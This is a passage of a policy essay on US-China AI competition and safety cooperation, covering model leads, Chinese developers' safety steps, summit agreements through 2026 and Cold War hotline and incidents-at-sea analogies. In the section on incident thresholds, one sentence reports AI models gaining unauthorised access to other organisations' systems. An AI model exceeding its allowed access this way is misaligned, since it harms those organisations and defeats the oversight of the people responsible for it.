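A country also cannot easily tell how long it could pause without losing its lead. McGuire, in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, found that V4 was roughly six months behind American models, with no sign that the gap was shrinking. But in June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that Z.AI's GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, could match models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks autonomously. A country that planned a six-month pause based on one estimate could find that its lead was only two months.

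Even a lead used well has limits. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, argue that export controls only delay the arrival of very capable Chinese AI. Americans could use the extra months to make their models safer and fix weaknesses in their computer systems. But this would not prevent an accident in a Chinese laboratory half a year later unless Chinese developers had also learned how to avoid it.

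Brundage and Werner also warn that if Chinese leaders came to see American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule, they might cut corners on safety to catch up. The American lead would then give the United States more time for safety work but make Chinese systems more dangerous. This is most likely if Washington treats the lead as a way to dominate China, and less likely if it openly uses the lead for tests and safeguards.

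### Does safety sell?

A more optimistic argument is that safety can help a country compete. Brundage and Werner think that clear American leadership on safety and security, with some sharing of what Americans learn, could make American products more appealing abroad. They compare this to the space race, when the United States helped build Intelsat, an international organisation for communications satellites. A country would also have more influence over global standards if other governments adopted its tests.

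So far, users have mostly chosen models for qualities other than safety. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, against 15.8 percent for American ones, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. In September 2025, 63 percent of the new models that people adapted from existing ones on the site were based on Chinese models. Safety results had been published for few Chinese models at the time. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand was so high that the company stopped taking new subscribers after three days, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. People who download free models may care less about safety than a bank or hospital does, so these figures don't show what the most cautious customers want.

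Customers have more reason to pay for safety that protects them than for safety that protects strangers. A bank wants a model that does not leak its clients' data or make expensive mistakes, because the bank would suffer the loss. It gains almost nothing if the model refuses to help a stranger design a pathogen. Similarly, car buyers pay for good brakes, but governments had to require cleaner exhausts. The dangers that matter most for safety cooperation mainly harm strangers, so competition for customers is unlikely to reduce them much unless governments or insurers make companies pay for the harm.

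Even so, Chinese companies began to do more about these dangers in the autumn of 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column (Thorbecke, 2026), lists several steps. Tencent published an 81-page report on its model Hy4 that included independent tests for the most serious risks, the first such report from a major Chinese company. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Z.AI checked GLM-5.3 for security risks before releasing its weights in stages.

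DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, an outside organisation, to test one of its models. Concordia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) explains that Concordia designed and ran the tests, that DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings, and that the two agreed on the fee in advance. The assessment appeared on 26 November. If the number in the model's name is a date, as is usual with DeepSeek's models, this version had been ready for about three months by then. Buyers who wanted to compare the risks before adopting the model would have needed the results sooner.

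Some of these steps required the companies to give something up. According to *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026), Tencent limited the cybersecurity data in Hy4's training to reduce the risk that people would use the model for attacks. This probably also makes it less useful for defending computer systems. The measure suits an open model because anyone who downloads the weights can remove its refusals but would have to train it further to add the missing knowledge. Tencent and Moonshot both trailed the leading American companies, yet they gave up some ability in a field that matters to national security. Their choice is evidence against the claim that Chinese developers will never sacrifice anything for safety.

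It is weaker evidence that safety attracts customers. Tencent (2026) did use safety in its marketing, presenting the release of Hy4's weights and safety documentation as part of a commitment to responsible open-source AI. But the companies also had to consider the Chinese state. In September a new version of the government's AI safety framework added the risk of losing control of AI, and officials later announced plans for a law covering AI's whole life cycle. The Communist Party has its own reason to care, since it would not want machines it cannot control. Companies that expect a law may be preparing for it, whatever their customers want.

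The record is also short and uneven. In May 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its measures of risk had risen severalfold as several models crossed an important threshold. Part of that rise may reflect more capable models rather than more careless companies. The new precautions still have to improve faster than the models do, and a few weeks of announcements are too little evidence to tell whether they will.

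Krugman criticized economists for promoting good policies as ways to beat Japan, and promoting safety as a way to win has the same weakness. If customers don't care about safety, politicians who supported it for the sake of exports will lose their reason to do so. The strategy could still work if the governments of large markets required test evidence before admitting a model, because a company with good evidence would gain sales and its country would gain influence over the tests. It would fail if those governments postponed their requirements or accepted tests so easy that every company passed.

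For China, safety and competitiveness already conflict over open weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* points out that open releases have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world and may improve foreigners' opinion of China. Beijing allowed the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. But no company can recall an open model if it proves dangerous, and that risk grows as the models improve. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought a change in the rules might be imminent. Alibaba has since kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed. That may be a precaution, but Alibaba can also charge for a model that nobody else can run.

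## Has talk of a race blocked safety cooperation between the United States and China?

In 2026 Tencent, OpenAI and Anthropic all took precautions that required some sacrifice, without waiting for Washington and Beijing to agree. The two governments have discussed the dangers of AI since 2023. If talk of a race blocks safety cooperation, we would expect them to have agreed on less when their leaders talked most about winning.

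### From Bletchley to Paris

In November 2023, Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. They promised to work together on the risks but took on no specific duties. On the second day, the United States, Britain and several allies agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models. China was not part of that agreement. Two weeks before the summit, the United States had tightened its restrictions on selling AI chips to China, and some British politicians had urged their government to withdraw China's invitation.

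Later that month President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI, which were held in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who now works at Anthropic, helped lead the American delegation. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. The two sides issued separate accounts and set no date for another meeting. On the same day, Biden raised tariffs on Chinese semiconductors and electric cars. His officials spoke of "strategic competition" more often than of a race, but they wanted as large a lead as possible.

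Biden and Xi did reach one understanding before Biden left office. In Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government recorded this in its own summary of the meeting, but neither proposed a way to verify it. Three days later, the commission that advises Congress on China called for a Manhattan Project for AGI.

In February 2025 about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at a summit in Paris. The United States refused to sign, and Vice President JD Vance told the summit that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". This is the clearest case of an American leader using the race frame while rejecting an international text on AI. But the statement contained little about dangerous systems, and Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity, so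 the refusal did little to reduce safety cooperation. Britain did not sign either, partly because it thought the statement did too little on national security.

### Three meetings in 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists American grievances against China from that month, including Michael Kratsios's accusation in a memo that Chinese entities were running "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. In September, before the next summit, Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) pointed out that the two countries had signed nothing in May.

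In the two weeks before that summit, Trump made some of his strongest statements about winning. On 13 September he said that "whoever wins AI wins". On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Justice Department). Hours later Xi stood beside him at the White House and said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

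Meanwhile, American officials were negotiating with China. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that week and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI between the countries, but it was only the first since an earlier one in Geneva.

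Both governments announced the result on 25 and 26 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh. The countries agreed to set up an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

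The American wording, quoted beside the Chinese in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same, except that it calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. The White House said both sides had agreed on that name, but the Chinese text doesn't use it. The announcement also left out details the channel needs to work. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other.

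Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Safety talks were planned alongside the meeting, but Thorbecke found little information about their outcome. Trump said that he and Xi agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not describe any. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the countries should coordinate against its risks and keep it under human control. The article mentions no agreement on AI.

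The next day Bessent told CNBC that there had been an agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The new understanding covers more than the 2024 nuclear one, but the 2024 one at least appeared in both governments' summaries.

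On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

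The United States and China have already endorsed human control in general terms and agreed in principle to tell each other about incidents. Independent checks would be new, since China was not part of the testing arrangement at Bletchley and Trump has accepted only voluntary tests at home. Burnham may therefore get signatures quickly if the checks are vague. An agreement that required governments to open their companies' models to outside testers would be much harder to reach.

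### What they accepted and what they left out

The table sorts the record by form of safety cooperation, from least to most demanding, with talks and declarations added at the top.

| Form | Accepted by both governments | Proposed but not agreed between them |
|---|---|---|
| Talks and declarations | Bletchley Declaration (2023), Geneva talks (2024), AI Dialogue (2026) | Paris statement (2025), which only China signed |
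| Incident channel | Agreed in principle (September 2026) | A worldwide alert system |
| Sharing safety research | Nothing specific | Exchanges between experts on how to evaluate models |
| Common tests | Nothing | Testing by governments, agreed by the US and its allies (2023) |
| Agreed limits | Human control of nuclear decisions (2024), human involvement in major military action (2026, by Bessent's account) | A ban on using AI to make biological weapons, a verified slowdown |

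The last row of the table has two entries, more than one might expect, but both are limits on things that neither government wanted to do anyway. Neither country's leaders want to let a machine start a nuclear war, so they give up almost nothing by promising not to allow it. The two countries have avoided any commitment that would slow their companies or let foreigners examine their models.

That explanation fits the missing ban on biological weapons less well. Amodei proposed the ban to the UN Security Council the day before the White House summit as an easy first step, to be followed by ways for governments to verify one another's promises and then by a global alert system. Both countries have already renounced biological weapons by treaty, and in 2025 Trump himself proposed using AI to verify that treaty, so they would give up little by agreeing to a ban. It may have been missing in September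 because nobody had prepared it in time, or because Trump did not want to endorse anything that looked like a global rule.

### Did race talk make a difference?

The dates don't support the simple claim that race talk prevents agreement. The dialogue and the incident channel came 12 days after Trump's remark about winning. Bessent proposed the channel in the same month he said nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. After Shenzhen he said that American laboratories must keep their lead, but that requiring a human in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". He, at least, seems able to believe in a race and negotiate about its dangers at the same time.

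Cooperation was weakest in 2025, when race talk was also prominent. Vance spoke in Paris in February, the White House published its plan for winning the race that July, and the two governments held no formal talks on AI safety. But they were also fighting a trade war that year, with tariffs above 100 percent for a time, and the new administration disliked AI regulation at home for reasons that had little to do with China. Race talk, the trade war or the dislike of regulation could each explain the lack of formal talks.

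The change in 2026 was probably due more to fear than to a shift in tone, since race talk continued throughout. After the Hugging Face attack, officials in both capitals had a concrete example of the kind of accident that could cross a border.

Talk of a race could still have limited how much the governments agreed to. A president who has told voters that winning is all that matters has a reason to keep any bargain with the rival small and vague. Roytburg noticed that Trump's public position did not match his administration's private diplomacy, as one would expect if the race frame made cooperation embarrassing. The unwritten guardrails of Shenzhen also fit this explanation. However, Bessent called the trade talks there "robust" and gave no specifics about those either. If the leaders were equally vague about tariffs, the vagueness about AI may reflect how Trump conducts summits.

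The record is good evidence that race talk does not make cooperation impossible. It is much weaker evidence on whether the September agreement would have had rules and deadlines without such talk. There are only about half a dozen meetings to compare, and nobody can observe what the two countries would have agreed to if their leaders had spoken differently.

### How rivals cooperated in the Cold War

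Washington and Moscow cooperated on safety during a real arms race. In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (2026), the former technology executive Chris Hyams contrasts today's race with the American response to the Soviet bomb of 1949, which he describes as a great international collaboration. The United States did help found the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, but it also expanded its arsenal from about 300 nuclear weapons in 1950 to more than 18,000 in 1960.

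During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, an important message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington in readable form. The delay led the two governments to agree in June 1963 to install a hotline. It carried written messages so that nobody would have to talk through an interpreter during a crisis. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and President Johnson sent aircraft to investigate. He used the hotline to tell Moscow why the planes were flying, so that the Soviets would not think the United States was joining the war.

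An AI incident channel would carry explanations like Johnson's. In *Beyond the AI Race*, an essay from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao argues that such explanations will matter more with AI, because a malfunction can look like a deliberate attack and officials may have little time to tell the difference.

A telephone line is not enough if officials don't know when to use it. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union set a threshold by agreeing to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The AI channel has no threshold so far, and it needs one more than the nuclear hotline did because AI incidents are common. Anthropic said on 9 September 2026 that it had found four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The US government may also learn of an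 AI accident only when a private company reports it, whereas Soviet and American leaders commanded the weapons they were worried about.

The agreement on incidents at sea dealt with a danger that both navies met every week. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely and sometimes collided. In May 1972 the two countries agreed that ships would keep clear of one another and signal their intentions, and that crews would not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side. Officers from the two navies met every year to review what had gone wrong. Collisions continued, and a Soviet submarine hit the American carrier *Kitty Hawk* in 1984. But the navies kept up their reviews in the early 1980s, even when President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire".

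A country sometimes wants its enemy to have better safety technology. In the early 1960s American officials described to the Soviets, in general terms, permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A lock on a Soviet warhead protected Americans from a rogue Soviet officer and did nothing to help Moscow win a war. But when China asked in the 1990s for information to develop its own locks, the Clinton administration refused because it thought the details would reveal too much about the design of American weapons. The Cold War was over by then, and the refusal had more to do with secrecy than with rivalry over who was ahead. American and Chinese laboratories face the same difficulty in sharing AI safety techniques.

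These agreements had several advantages over a slowdown. They left each side free to build as many weapons as it liked, so neither had to worry much that the other would gain more from the deal. Each side could also see whether the other was complying. A captain, for example, knows when another ship has cut across the bow. And there was little of the fear of cheating that makes a trust dilemma hard to escape, because neither side could gain an advantage by secretly refusing to answer a hotline.

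Limits on the weapons themselves depended much more on verification. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests, which were harder to tell from earthquakes. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets offered no more than three. The rhetoric that summer was the same for both kinds of test, but only a ban on underground tests needed inspectors.

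Rhetoric may also have mattered in the 1963 case. Ten days before the hotline agreement, President Kennedy gave a speech asking Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Soviet Union, and the Soviet press printed it. The test ban followed within two months. The speech may have helped by making Moscow more confident that Washington was serious. But Kennedy gave it because both leaders already wanted agreements after the Cuban missile crisis, so its effect can't be separated from that of the crisis.

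### Who blames whom

Chinese officials and writers often blame the race frame itself for the lack of cooperation. Xiao makes the fullest case, arguing that when leaders present AI as a race, speed becomes the priority and sharing information becomes politically sensitive. Officials then start to see even a rival's precautions as strategic moves, and anyone who proposes cooperation seems to be conceding an advantage. Xiao would begin with joint exercises on AI failures and an agreed vocabulary for risks. The argument is plausible, and the suspicion of a rival's precautions resembles the security dilemma, but the essay gives no example of an agreement that failed for this reason.

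State media make the accusation more bluntly. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), published in the *Global Times*, quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University as saying that containing China is pushing safety aside in American policy. It also quotes Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who wanted some guardrails but warned that losing the lead to China would be a national security threat. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good governance of AI.

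Guo was responding to Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown. The essay's passages about China may have been necessary to win over Americans who fear losing the race, but they also gave Beijing an easy reason to dismiss the proposal. This is one of the few cases in which talk of a race visibly damaged a safety proposal, though Beijing might have dismissed it anyway because Amodei also wanted tighter chip controls.

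Chinese officials have an interest in blaming American attitudes, because the remedy they suggest usually includes lifting American restrictions. China's record is mixed. It signed the AI summit declarations at Bletchley and in Paris, but it broke off nuclear arms control talks with Washington in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. The launch looks at least partly like an attempt to lead a rival group.

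Some Americans see all of China's AI diplomacy as part of the race, and some Chinese commentators suspect the same of American safety proposals. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) treats Chinese proposals at the United Nations as a threat to America's position. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, warned before the September summit that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology, according to *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026). These suspicions could weaken cooperation even if every proposal were sincere. The Chinese suspicion is based on actions as well as words, because Washington has used national security to justify blacklists and export controls.

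Other Americans blame their own companies. Hyams, who sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI guardrails, calls the claim that any slowdown would hand the race to China a "self-serving con". He points out that the administration making this claim has also allowed Nvidia to sell chips to China. But the sales are weak evidence of insincerity, since officials may have meant them to keep China dependent on American chips.

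### Other reasons for thin cooperation

The difficulty of verification is the most important alternative explanation for the missing limits. Nuclear tests shake the ground and missile silos are visible to satellites, but a government can't easily tell from outside whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Amodei's sequence at the Security Council put verification before the alert system in recognition of this problem. Without verification, a slowdown would be hard to agree on even if no politician had ever mentioned a race.

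Secrecy affects the modest forms of cooperation too. In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du explain that a company that reports a failure makes everyone else safer, but damages its own reputation and may show attackers where it is weak. A government that passes the report to a rival takes an even greater risk. Zhang and Du still think the United States could cooperate on containing incidents without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down, because both countries would suffer if an attack spread through shared software and third countries. Their argument is stronger for attacks that neither government wants than for methods that the countries' own intelligence services would like to keep.

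China suspended regular talks on safety at sea between the two armed forces in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The talks resumed only in 2024. The American and Soviet navies, by contrast, kept meeting through political quarrels. In Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi's remark about Taiwan comes directly after his remark about AI. A crisis over the island could therefore halt the AI talks when the two countries most needed them. An agreement is more likely to survive such a crisis if technical officials run it and neither leader can use it to signal displeasure.

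New chip controls have repeatedly coincided with diplomacy. Washington tightened the controls two weeks before Bletchley and again three days before Shenzhen, and restrictions on overseas data centres took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved afterwards. Xi had made looser controls one of his main requests in September. If Beijing regards safety cooperation as something to trade for chips, it has a reason to hold back until Washington loosens the controls.

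China would probably resent the controls just as much if Americans had never spoken of a race. But this talk may have made the controls easier to adopt and harder to relax, since an official who loosens them has to explain why America is helping its competitor.

Thorbecke argues that governments should keep safety talks apart from the economic contest and should not offer concessions on chips or tariffs in return for promises about dangers that threaten both countries. Unofficial meetings come closest to this separation. Chinese and Western groups have held about a dozen since 2023, with officials attending in a private capacity or not at all, and the meetings continued during the two years without official talks. Participants can prepare an agreement but can't commit anyone to it.

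The official talks are tied to trade. Bessent, who leads the American side on AI, is also its chief tariff negotiator, and the September agreement was listed alongside a tariff cut on $30 billion of goods. This link put AI on both presidents' agendas, which a committee of engineers could not have done, but it also means that a trade dispute could delay talks about runaway AI agents. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they will also have to decide what happens to their tariff truce.
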